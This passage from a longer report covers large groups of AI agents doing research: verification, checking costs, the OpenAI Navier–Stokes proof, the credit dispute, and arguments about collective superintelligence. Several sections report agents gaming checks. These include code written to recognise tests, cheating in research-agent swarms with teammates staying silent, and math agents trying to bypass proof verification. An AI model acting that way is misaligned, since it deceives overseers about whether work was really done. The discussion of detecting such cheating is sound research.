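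Teams of six did no better than teams of three, for both people and GPT-4.1 agents. Giving agents different personas did not raise GPT-4.1's creativity either, which is evidence against using assigned perspectives to create useful variety. The way agents discussed ideas did matter. GPT-4.1 teams scored 0.212 without discussion and 0.308 when they repeatedly proposed a new idea and compared it with earlier ones. The o3 model, which reasons at length before answering, gained much less from discussion at its highest effort setting.

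The human teams had at most 12 minutes for each task, and more than half of their members were students. Professional designers with a week might do much better. Raters also judged the ideas without testing them, so the study cannot show whether any would reduce plastic waste.

*Superminds Test* reports very different results. Researchers posted 2,158 difficult academic questions on Moltbook, a social network with more than two million AI agents. No agent commented on 98.4% of the posts. Discussions reached the right answer to only 0.14% of the questions, while two leading models working alone answered 7.0% and 15.7% correctly. On the 35 questions that received comments, 8.6% of the discussions reached the right answer, compared with 14.3% and 20.0% for the two models.

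Easier tasks showed that the agents mostly lacked attention, not ability. In one, the researchers scattered the facts needed for a simple arithmetic problem across several comments. Agents ignored 93 of the 103 problems, but 11 of their 12 attempted solutions were correct. In another task, they only had to read a number and post the next one in a sequence. Of the 50 posts, 35 got no reply, and most of the replies to the others were irrelevant.

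Moltbook's agents had no duty to answer and gained nothing from doing so, so the test reveals little about what they could do in an organised research setting. It does refute the idea that a large enough population of agents will start solving problems together unprompted. Three agents were enough in Hu's teams, which had a task, a speaking order and a reason to finish.

### How a collective decides what to keep

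A vote records what agents believe, and they may share a belief for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. A collective that produces thousands of results therefore needs verifiers, which are ways of deciding whether a result is correct. Verifiers vary greatly in what they can establish.

| Verifier | What a pass shows | How a bad result can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Every step follows from the stated assumptions | The formal statement differs from the intended one |
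| Software tests | The program works on the cases tried | It fails on cases that nobody tried |
| Experiment | The prediction held under these conditions | Chance, faulty equipment or a badly designed trial |
| Ranking tournament | Judges preferred this result to its rivals | All the rivals are poor, or the judges share a bias |
| Reviewer agent | One model found no serious fault | The reviewer makes the same mistake as the author |

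A proof checker is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how many earlier attempts failed. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, for example, came with a computer-checked proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but that is usually far less work than checking a long proof line by line.

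Software tests run a program on inputs for which the correct output is known. They are fast enough for a collective to use thousands of times a day. But a program can pass every test and still fail in use, and an agent under pressure to pass may write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected outputs.

Questions about the physical world require experiments, and chance can affect their results. If each of 10,000 useless drugs has a 5% probability of appearing to work in a trial, about 500 will pass. Scientists deal with this by repeating experiments. In 2015, a large group of psychologists reported repeating 100 published studies. Almost all the original studies had found statistically significant effects, but only 36% of the repetitions did.

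Replication is slow for human researchers and does little for their careers. A collective can repeat any computational experiment for the cost of the compute. But if a second agent only reruns the first one's code, it will reproduce any errors in that code. Singer and Garzino Demo suggest that a separate group of agents should review or replicate a finished result without seeing how the first group reached it. Using a different model for that group would make the check more independent.

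Research proposals often have no right answer to test. In a ranking tournament, judges compare two proposals at a time and the software updates each one's rating, usually with the Elo system from chess. If two proposals have ratings R₁ and R₂, the expected chance that the first wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)),

so a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about 91% of the time. Comparing every pair among 1,000 proposals would take 499,500 judgements, but ten rounds in which each proposal meets one rival take only 5,000 and may be enough to find a promising group near the top. A high rating shows only that a proposal beat its rivals in the judges' opinion.

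Reviewer agents are the closest equivalent to human peer review. Kim and colleagues tested the idea by using one model's answers to mark another's. The marking model gave credit for wrong answers that matched its own mistakes, so it overrated weaker models, particularly those from the same company. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong. The second fault matters more for a collective that aims to go beyond existing knowledge, since its reviewers might reject the results that do so.

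Adding reviewers may not rescue a rejected idea if they all make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who ranked job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been random and independent, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, but 20 reviewer agents could similarly all reject an unusual research proposal for the same bad reason.

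Human reviewers often disagree. When the organisers of a leading AI conference had two committees assess the same 166 papers in 2014, the committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. Adding reviewers helps more when their errors differ, so a third or fourth human opinion is likely to add more information than a third or fourth copy of the same model.

### When checking sets the pace

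Agents have made ideas cheap, and checking has not become cheaper to the same extent. If producing a candidate result costs a and checking it costs c, a budget B pays for

B / (a + c)

checked results. Say an idea costs $1 to produce and $9 to check. A budget of $1,000 then covers 100 checked ideas. Making ideas free would raise the number to 111, while halving the cost of checking would raise it to 182. Once checking accounts for most of the cost, better or cheaper idea generators make little difference unless they also produce a higher proportion of good ideas.

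The accuracy of checking matters even more when good results are rare. Let s be the share of candidates that are correct, t the chance that the verifier accepts a correct one, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The share of accepted results that are correct is

s × t / (s × t + (1 − s) × f).

Suppose agents produce a million candidate solutions, of which 100 are correct, and a reviewer accepts all the correct ones and 1% of the wrong ones. The reviewer is right 99% of the time, but only 1% of the roughly 10,100 results it accepts are correct. Running ten times as many agents would give the collective ten times as many correct results, but also about 100,000 wrong ones to sort through.

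A second reviewer whose errors were independent of the first's would cut the wrong results from about 10,000 to 100, so half of the accepted results would be correct. A third independent reviewer would leave about one wrong result. But if the second reviewer were a copy of the first and repeated half of its mistakes, about 5,000 wrong results would remain, and only 2% of the accepted results would be correct. The correlation between reviewers' errors can therefore matter more than the number of reviewers, as in a jury.

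A proof checker avoids this problem because it should accept no invalid proofs (f = 0). Any number of agents can then search for a proof, and the collective can keep whatever passes. In fields that depend on reviewers' opinions or slow experiments, more agents may only produce a longer queue of results waiting to be checked. This difference also affects how far AI could speed up its own development, since some of that work is easy to test and some is not.

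### Cheating and reporting it

The wrong results discussed so far have been honest mistakes, but agents can also learn to satisfy a verifier without doing the work. In September 2026, Paglieri and colleagues examined cheating in swarms of research agents and whistleblowing, in which agents report misconduct by others. Human scientists also cheat and report misconduct, and colleagues who have seen the raw data are often better placed than outside reviewers to notice fraud.

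Whistleblowing should, in principle, be easier to arrange in an AI collective than in a human institution. An agent has no career to protect, and software can keep a full record of what every agent did, which makes accusations easier to check. Whether agents report one another may still depend on their incentives. A common reward encourages agents to share information, but it also gives them a reason to stay silent if a teammate's cheating raises everyone's score. Rewarding agents individually gives rivals a reason to report cheating, and also to make false accusations, which take time to investigate.

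Similarity between agents can also let cheating go unreported, because a copy of the cheating agent may regard the same shortcut as legitimate. An operator could instead have a different model look for misconduct, give it access to the complete records, and reward it only for reports that turn out to be true. Someone would then have to verify each report.

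## What large groups of AI agents have done in research

Experiments on agent teams have mostly used a few dozen agents and problems with known answers. In September 2026, OpenAI gave about 10,000 agents a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for roughly 90 years, and the agents solved it in 88 hours. Smaller groups have worked on biology, where results are harder to check, and on software, where results are easier to compare with what people had already built.

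### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p = Δu + f, with ∇ · u = 0,

where u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The term Δu represents viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion.

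In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow always have solutions in a generalised sense. Nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

The official problem has four versions, and settling any one of them counts as a solution. Versions A and B state that a smooth flow with no outside force stays smooth forever. Versions C and D state that some flow breaks down, and they allow a smooth outside force. Proving C therefore leaves open whether a flow can break down without an outside force.

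OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of statements C and D in the official problem description. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. The fluid's energy stays finite, but its speed becomes infinite. The flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a long, thin shape, turning faster as its core shrinks.

The hard part is keeping the force smooth. The equation gives the force needed to produce any velocity that becomes infinite, but that force normally becomes infinite too, so the example does not count. In OpenAI's vortex, the terms of the equation become very large but cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force. A later paper, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), explains that the construction starts from a flow that is symmetric about an axis and adds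 rapid oscillations, which turn the non-smooth remainder into a smooth force.

### How OpenAI divided the work

OpenAI had been training a new model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and they set agents running the new model to work on all six that were still open, along with some easier problems. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI sorted them into groups of different sizes, and they could message only agents in their own group.

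Different groups received different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove A or B while others tried to prove C or D. Without such instructions, the agents might all have tried to prove the same statements. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started together gave a new code branch exactly the same name. In another, agents could build anything impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program.

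The first success came on one of the easier problems, the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without the viscosity term. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and proved that the equations can break down with no outside force. OpenAI then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the big problems, moved agents to it from the others, and gave them the Euler proof to read.

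OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches. It later used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from every group and put them into new prompts. The group that found the solution had received one of these prompts. The agents finished on 5 September, and GPT-6 Astra, an older model, took another 17 hours to translate the proof into the formal language Lean and verify it.

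Human researchers did part of the coordinator's job. They chose the problems, assigned the versions, moved agents after the Euler result, decided when to pool the groups' findings, and switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model partway through. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits mathematicians at OpenAI with the result and describes the agents as working "under their direction".

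While solving Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. They used far more tokens on reasoning and calculation than on writing to one another. Most of the 10,000 agents probably read only a small share of the messages, because if each message was 500 tokens long, an agent reading them all would have read about a hundred times as much as it wrote.

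### Eighty-eight hours in human terms

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do 880,000 agent-hours of work. If an agent-hour equals an hour of human work and a person works 2,000 hours a year, that is 440 years of work for one person.

This figure overstates the agent-hours. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the effort grew from roughly 100 agents to as many as 10,000. If it reached full size only after the Euler result, which took about 50 hours, the full group ran for at most 38 hours, or 380,000 agent-hours.

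The conversion to human time is weaker still. Patel instead estimated that a person would need 4,000 years of full-time thinking to produce 130 billion tokens, assuming people think at about 200 words a minute. The 880,000-hour count gives 440 years because it implies that each agent wrote about nine times as fast as that. Neither estimate accounts for the thousands of agents that may have followed the same dead ends, or for how much of their thinking mathematicians do without words.

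The cost is easier to estimate. OpenAI executives put it in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). In a blog post about the announcement, the programmer Willison (2026) calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million. OpenAI's real costs for an unreleased model could be quite different.

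### A correct proof that few could follow

Lean confirmed that the proof was valid, but it could not make the proof easy to understand. The manuscript ran to 166 pages. Two weeks after its release, mathematicians were still trying to unpack it, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved...*

People have since partly caught up. By November, mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai had written a simplified, self-contained proof, though it is still more than 110 pages long. Another rewriting appeared in two parts, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) and *Part II* (2026), with AI tools helping to draft and polish the text. If results that take days to produce and months to absorb become common, the field will fall behind. The next group of agents can build on a formally verified theorem before any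 person understands it.

A proof checker also does not stop agents from trying to cheat it. Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 formal mathematics problems, ranging from simple exercises to open conjectures, and shared findings on a bulletin board. Under their instructions, any attempt to bypass verification would earn no credit, yet the newsletter's headline calls them "cheating math agents".

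### The dispute over credit

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems for almost a year. According to Willison's summary of Buckmaster's statement, the pair used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex heavily and had a breakthrough on 15 August. They then heard that word of a major result had reached OpenAI, contacted the company, and learned that it had a team working on a related problem with a similar approach.

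Buckmaster asked when OpenAI had sent its first prompt, and eventually learned that it had done so within the previous few days, after information about the pair's work had reached the company. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and, he says, got no answer. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted the pair's method. The Pioneer quotes him as saying that he was making no accusation about the training data.

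OpenAI agrees that the rumour prompted its effort and says it realised only later that the rumour concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. In its announcement, OpenAI said that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. It later said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model, as Live Science reported in September 2026 in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*.

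The two sides agree on some of the mathematics. OpenAI acknowledges that the pair were the first to prove that the Euler equations can break down under an outside force. Its own Euler proof covers the case without a force, and the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck said the model reached it by a totally different method. Scientific American reports, however, that the full Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's.

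The Lean proof shows that the theorem is true, but not where the ideas came from. To settle any of this, outsiders would need the agents' records and details of the training data. If the model had learned the pair's approach in training, the agents would have started with part of the solution, and their success would be weaker evidence that a large group can find such an approach by itself. Even by OpenAI's account, a rumour that someone had succeeded was useful, because it made an expensive attempt look worthwhile.

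On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they also proved the corresponding result for the Euler equations. They relied heavily on AI, and computers can check both proofs. Terence Tao described the Navier–Stokes proof that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*.

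The new Navier–Stokes result is stronger than OpenAI's because it uses no external force, and zero counts as a smooth force. It answers the question that a proof of version C leaves open. A few people with AI tools went further than 10,000 agents had, but they took much longer and could study OpenAI's proof for the last ten weeks of their work.

### Diseases, bacteria and data

In October 2026 OpenAI published a study that used thousands of agents to investigate a disease resembling Parkinson's. Agents can compare far more papers and datasets than a laboratory's staff could, but biology has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. Any cause they propose for a disease still has to be tested in experiments on cells or animals, and any treatment in trials with patients.

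Google announced its AI Co-Scientist in 2025, and *Nature* published a paper on it in 2026. The system has only a few kinds of agent. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language. Some agents propose hypotheses, others criticise and combine them, and a tournament ranks them to select which get more work. The scientist can add ideas or corrections at any stage and chooses what to test in the laboratory. In one project, the system suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. Some of them inhibited leukaemia cells in laboratory dishes, although many drugs that do this later fail in patients.

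Co-Scientist's most publicised result concerned pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working out how one family of them reaches so many different species. They had found, but not yet published, that these pieces of DNA borrow tails from various viruses. After two days, Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first. But Penadés told *New Scientist* that the necessary facts had already appeared in separate publications. The agents' achievement was to put those facts together, whereas the laboratory also had to obtain some of them and prove the explanation right.

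Kosmos, from the start-up Edison Scientific, analyses data that a scientist already has. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Kosmos*. In a run of up to 12 hours, one type of agent analyses the data while another searches the literature, and both record their findings in a shared, structured summary of the project. The agents carry out about 200 separate tasks, read 1,500 papers and execute 42,000 lines of code in an average run. Edison initially charged about $200 per run.

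Independent scientists checked 102 statements from Kosmos's reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. Of the statements based on data analysis, 85.5% were accurate. The least accurate statements, at 57.9%, were those that combined several findings into an interpretation, which is usually what a scientist most wants from a report.

Scientists who worked with Edison estimated that one long Kosmos run did as much as they would have done in about six months, although this is an impression rather than a measurement. The Kosmos paper highlights seven discoveries. Three of them reproduced human findings that Kosmos had not seen during its run. These reproductions are good evidence that the method works, but they add nothing new to the field.

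### Sixteen agents write a compiler

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch. A compiler translates code into instructions that a processor can carry out. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and almost 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler could build Linux, the operating system that runs most servers.

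The agents had no coordinator. Each one claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared folder, and if the task was already taken, it chose another. Carlini's main job was to design the tests the agents used to check whether they were making progress.

Working in parallel went well while hundreds of small tests were failing, since each agent could repair a different fault. But compiling Linux was a single test. All 16 agents hit the same fault, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes, so the group was no more useful than one agent. Carlini solved this by compiling most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If Linux then failed to work, the agents' compiler must have mishandled at least one of those files. Different agents received different files, so they could work in parallel again.

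A person had to recognise that one large problem could be split into many small ones, as OpenAI's researchers did when they assigned different versions of Navier–Stokes. The tests were just as important. The groups that built fantasy games for Anthropic had no comparable test of whether a game was good.

### How much was due to the group

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on multi-agent systems, would give less than 10% of the credit for the success on the Millennium Prize problem to the use of many agents. He thinks the main reason for it was a very capable general model that could work for a long time, and that people notice the agents because they are new and striking. Imas and colleagues reported his estimate as a share of recent breakthroughs in general, but in the transcript that 许 published, he was speaking only about the Millennium Prize problem.

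Brown's figure is a judgement, though he knows the system far better than outsiders do. OpenAI has not tried to solve the problem with a single agent, and Brown admits there is little good science on groups of this size. He says the benefit depends heavily on the task. In his view, mathematics divides among agents quite well and web research very well, but 10,000 agents would not help much with writing a novel.

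A percentage of credit may also be the wrong measure. If one agent running the new model would have failed, and 10,000 agents running an older model would have failed too, then the new model and the large group were both necessary, and no split of the credit would be more correct than another.

Other results suggest that group size matters less than the model. The Euler proof took about 5,000 agent-hours, less than 1% of the maximum for Navier–Stokes. An even smaller effort defeated HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that one model working with one researcher had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

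Running many agents has two benefits that are easy to confuse. A thousand agents that never communicate still make a thousand attempts, and can use a large budget in a short time. Any further gain from sharing results is the benefit of coordination. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that most of the multi-agent systems it had examined did not need much coordination. Brown's remark is about using many agents in general and does not separate the two benefits.

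An experiment could separate them by changing only how the agents coordinate, as Kim and colleagues did with much smaller teams. OpenAI would keep the model, the stored copy of the internet and the budget of 130 billion tokens from the Navier–Stokes run. If agents worked at the same average speed as in that run, different arrangements would take very different amounts of time.

| Arrangement | Time needed to use the same budget |
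|---|---|
| 1 agent | about 100 years |
| 100 agents that communicate | about a year |
| 1,000 agents that communicate | 37 days |
| 10,000 agents that communicate | 88 hours |
| 10,000 agents that never communicate | 88 hours |

A single agent is not feasible at that budget, so the most informative comparison is between the last two rows. Agents in the isolated arrangement would receive no messages, no summaries from Codex and no Euler proof. If they solved the problem about as often as the agents that communicated, coordination would have added little, and the gain would have come from the number of attempts. If they almost never solved it, Brown's estimate would be too low. Another arrangement could give isolated agents only the Euler proof, to test whether sharing that result accounted for most of the difference.

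One run of each kind would not be enough, because either could succeed or fail by luck. Ten runs of each would cost about $130 million at public prices and would still detect only a large difference. Brown says a thorough study with 10,000 agents would be too expensive, and suggests starting with groups of 64, 128 and 256. Researchers could give such groups many problems of moderate difficulty, though the results might not apply to a problem that needs a much larger search.

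### Compared with human fields

Nobody has counted how much work mathematicians put into Navier–Stokes. If 200 of them had spent half their time on it since the prize was announced in 2000, that would come to 2,600 working years, more than the estimate of 440 years for the agents and less than Patel's 4,000. The agents' clearest advantage was speed, since they took less than four days.

They also started with nearly everything that human mathematicians had published. The papers that rework OpenAI's proof cite many earlier advances. Tao had proved that an averaged version of the equations can break down. A 2024 study of fluid moving through porous material had produced a breakdown with a smooth source, which plays a role similar to that of the force in OpenAI's proof. Equally able agents with only the mathematics of 1934 would have had far more to do.

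Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence gives the human side 300,000 years of expert work. That is far more than any real field has spent on Navier–Stokes, and about 75 times Patel's estimate for the agents. Well-organised experts with that much time might have solved the problem too. But the proof that Buckmaster and Alpöge produced with AI would not count as a success for the human side, because the standard limits it to technology available by 2010.

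The run's other results also matter, because superintelligence requires reliable success on almost every task. OpenAI's agents attempted six Millennium Prize problems and solved one. The other five did not get a full trial, because OpenAI moved agents away from them after the Euler result. Brown said the company had not expected to solve any, and he had previously expected a solution to one in about 2028.

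In the other fields, the agents mostly matched or approached what people had done. Co-Scientist reached an explanation that a laboratory had already found, and three of Kosmos's seven main discoveries repeated human ones. The compiler passed about 99% of most standard tests, but the programs it produced ran slower than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off. Volunteers and companies have been improving GCC since 1987, and sixteen agents came close to matching part of that work in two weeks, though they could use GCC to find the right answers.

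## From a large AI organisation to superintelligence: the argument and its limits

OpenAI's agents solved one problem that had defeated a whole field, but a superintelligence would have to outperform the best human institutions on virtually all tasks. The case that a large enough collective could do this rests on four premises:

1. There are AI agents that match a typical human on most cognitive tasks.
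2. Their owners can run them in very large numbers.
3. Good organisation turns larger numbers into greater capability.
4. The resulting capability exceeds that of the best human institutions on virtually all tasks.

The last premise does not follow from the other three. Each added agent could make a collective more capable, yet its capability could still level off below that of a large research field. A collective could also overtake human institutions in mathematics and software but not in medicine.

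### Able agents in large numbers

Today's agents are closer to the human level in software and mathematics than in most other work. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that current methods will not produce AGI without additions such as continual learning and a much larger working memory. A collective can combine agents with different strengths, but it will usually lack any skill that all its agents lack.

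The premise about numbers is easier to support. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. If a researcher's daily work takes a model about 500,000 tokens, those computers could do the work of 20 million researchers. Because the token count is uncertain, Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem each wrote about 1.2 million tokens in eight hours, which would put the estimate at about 8 million researchers.

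Genewein and colleagues' standard compares the AI system with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. Matching ten years of work by 30,000 experts in a single year would take about 68,000 copies, so even the lowest estimate is more than enough. However, that estimate assumes that an expert-level agent needs no more compute to run than today's models, and that OpenAI stops using this compute for its customers.

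According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour.

### What organisation could add

Genewein and colleagues base their case for the third premise partly on human institutions. A modern research institute can tackle problems across several disciplines that no polymath could handle alone. A group of agents could likewise divide a problem too large for any one agent's context window. Because agents can exchange information quickly and share the same goals, they could follow a central plan more closely than people do, or they could coordinate through markets.

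Genewein and colleagues also find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level agents, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, would amount to superintelligence. That argument relies on speed as well as organisation. They suggest that a collective's capability might grow in proportion to its size, or even faster, but acknowledge that researchers poorly understand how abilities emerge in groups of agents. They also leave open whether copies of one model can benefit from working together the way specialists do.

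Experiments support the organisation premise for work that divides easily and has a reliable verifier. On tasks with many dependent steps, teams of agents have often done worse than a single agent. The premise therefore holds for only some tasks, which makes it harder to reach a conclusion about virtually all of them.

### Savings that pay for more agents

Recursive improvement usually means that AI helps write the code for better AI. Genewein and colleagues compare this to genetic evolution and add two processes that resemble later human history. In the first, agents can produce papers, tools and data that make later agents more capable, as human culture does. In the second, which they call cooperative recursive self-improvement, groups of agents can divide their work more finely and use the resources they save to grow. As a human example, they say that Einstein could not have developed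 general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt for his food.

Suppose training a specialist in chip testing costs $10 million, and each specialist copy does a year's work for $50,000 less than a generalist would. The training pays for itself within a year only if there is work for at least 200 copies. A collective with work for 150 would stick with generalists. If it doubled in size and had work for 300, the specialists would save $15 million in a year, $5 million more than the training cost. The collective could spend that $5 million on more agents, which might make some rarer specialism worthwhile.

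Enlarging a group once gives a single gain. If the budget stays fixed, each agent gets a smaller share of it, and coordination takes up more of that share as the group grows. Under cooperative improvement, the savings from each round of improvement pay for the next, so the collective can grow without outside money or a better model.

How much more work a collective could do depends on how quickly the savings shrink. If each round cut the cost of a task by 10%, a collective on a constant budget could do 2.9 times as much work after ten rounds. If the saving were 10% in the first round and halved in each round after that, the collective would never do more than about 1.23 times its original work.

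Nobody has shown cooperative improvement continuing for many rounds. The closest existing system is probably Economy of Minds, in which rich agents multiplied, but their money was virtual, so they did not buy extra compute with their profits. Genewein and colleagues see arguments both for and against specialisation playing a major role in future.

### The research equation

Economists have a standard equation for research in which progress depends on both the number of researchers and the progress already made. Let A be the level of a technology and N the number of researchers, who may be people or agents. In a form of Charles Jones's growth model,

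dA/dt = θ × N^λ × A^(1−β),

where dA/dt is the rate at which A rises and θ (the Greek letter theta) represents how productive researchers are. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort, and β for how much harder new ideas become to find as the technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = θ × N^λ / A^β.

If β were zero, a team of constant size could keep improving the technology by the same percentage every year. If β is positive, the same team achieves smaller percentage gains as A rises.

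Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found falling research productivity in every industry and product they examined. They estimated that keeping up Moore's law required an 18-fold rise in researchers. If the density of chips doubled every two years for 44 years, it doubled 22 times, and each doubling needed about 14% more researchers than the last. With λ = 1, that corresponds to a β of about 0.19.

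For a harder case, suppose that λ = 0.5, β = 1 and A doubles every year. The growth rate is then proportional to √N/A. When A doubles, √N must double too if growth is to continue at the same rate, so N must quadruple. A collective of 10,000 agents would need 40,000 a year later and about 10 million after five years. In general, every doubling of A requires N to grow by a factor of

2^(β/λ).

AI research differs from chip research because progress can supply some of the extra researchers. Ord explains that A often stands for computational efficiency in recent models, so when A doubles, the same hardware can run twice as many agents. In the example above, N would double without new hardware, but it needs to quadruple to keep the growth rate constant, so the growth rate would fall by about 29% with each doubling of A. Growth speeds up only if λ is greater than β.

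Chan and colleagues calculate that with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the previous one if AI did all the research and neither compute nor data limited it. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster than today after about a year and a half.

Those exponents are averages of estimates for three areas of AI research in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The estimates are based on little data. The central estimates of λ/β range from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, where progress would slow down. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from hardware.

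A λ of 1.40 is surprising because it implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6. Ord's measurements of swarms suggest a λ of between about 0.5 and 0.7. But it would be wrong to use that figure in the equation and leave β at 1.01. When N and A have both grown at steady rates, the data can be used to estimate only the ratio of λ to β, so a lower λ would imply a lower β too.

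Ord points out that a model in which A measures only efficiency describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. It predicts more agents of the same ability, so predicting superintelligence from it still requires the organisation premise. Chan and colleagues similarly note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. If so, improving each agent would help more than the equation suggests, and adding agents would help less.

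Naam tentatively estimates that the current feedback from AI to AI research is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. Chan and colleagues agree that AI has not reached that threshold but think newer systems are probably approaching it. A collective might not need to reach it, because the human standard is fixed at experts with the technology of 2010. Ordinary growth could take a collective past that standard if it continued for long enough.

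### Seven possible bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues list seven obstacles between AGI and superintelligence, with possible ways around each. They do not claim to know which would stop progress and which would only slow it.

| Bottleneck | Premise it threatens most | Possible way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little good training data | Human-level agents exist | Agents generate data in simulations and by practising |
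| Too little money, energy or hardware | Owners can run very large numbers | Greater efficiency, and income from AI products |
| Limits of today's neural networks | Human-level agents exist | New methods, which existing AI may help to find |
| Research gets harder | Capability exceeds human institutions | More artificial researchers, and better ones |
| Difficulty forming new abstractions | Organisation adds capability | Larger groups, and learning directly from the physical world |
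| Lack of reliable evaluation | Organisation adds capability | AI helps to write tests and assess results |
| Deliberate slowdown | Owners can run very large numbers | Competition between companies and countries overrides it |

Genewein and colleagues think the growing difficulty of research may be only a minor obstacle, because they find it hard to believe that millions of artificial researchers would have a negligible effect. They limit this claim to the thinking involved in research, since experiments need other resources.

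### Compute for experiments

If AI researchers need large computers to test their ideas, adding agents may do little good without adding computers for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments. They combine research labour L with experimental compute K into a total research effort, F. If both matter equally at the start, the formula is

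F = (½K^s + ½L^s)^(1/s), with s = (σ − 1)/σ.

The number σ (sigma) measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose K and L both start at 1, then labour (L) grows a thousandfold while K stays at 1. If σ = 2.58, total effort grows about 330-fold. If σ = 0.5, total effort less than doubles, however much labour the collective adds. As σ approaches zero, the gain from extra labour also approaches zero.

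Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got two contradictory answers. When they measured experiments by the compute used, σ was 2.58. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was about zero.

The price of compute explains the difference. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as buyers do when one input can easily replace another. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of one experiment at that scale rose faster than pay. Companies still spent a growing share on these experiments, which suggests they could not do research without them.

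If σ is below 1, runaway improvement in software is possible only if β is negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, runaway improvement is possible whenever λ exceeds β.

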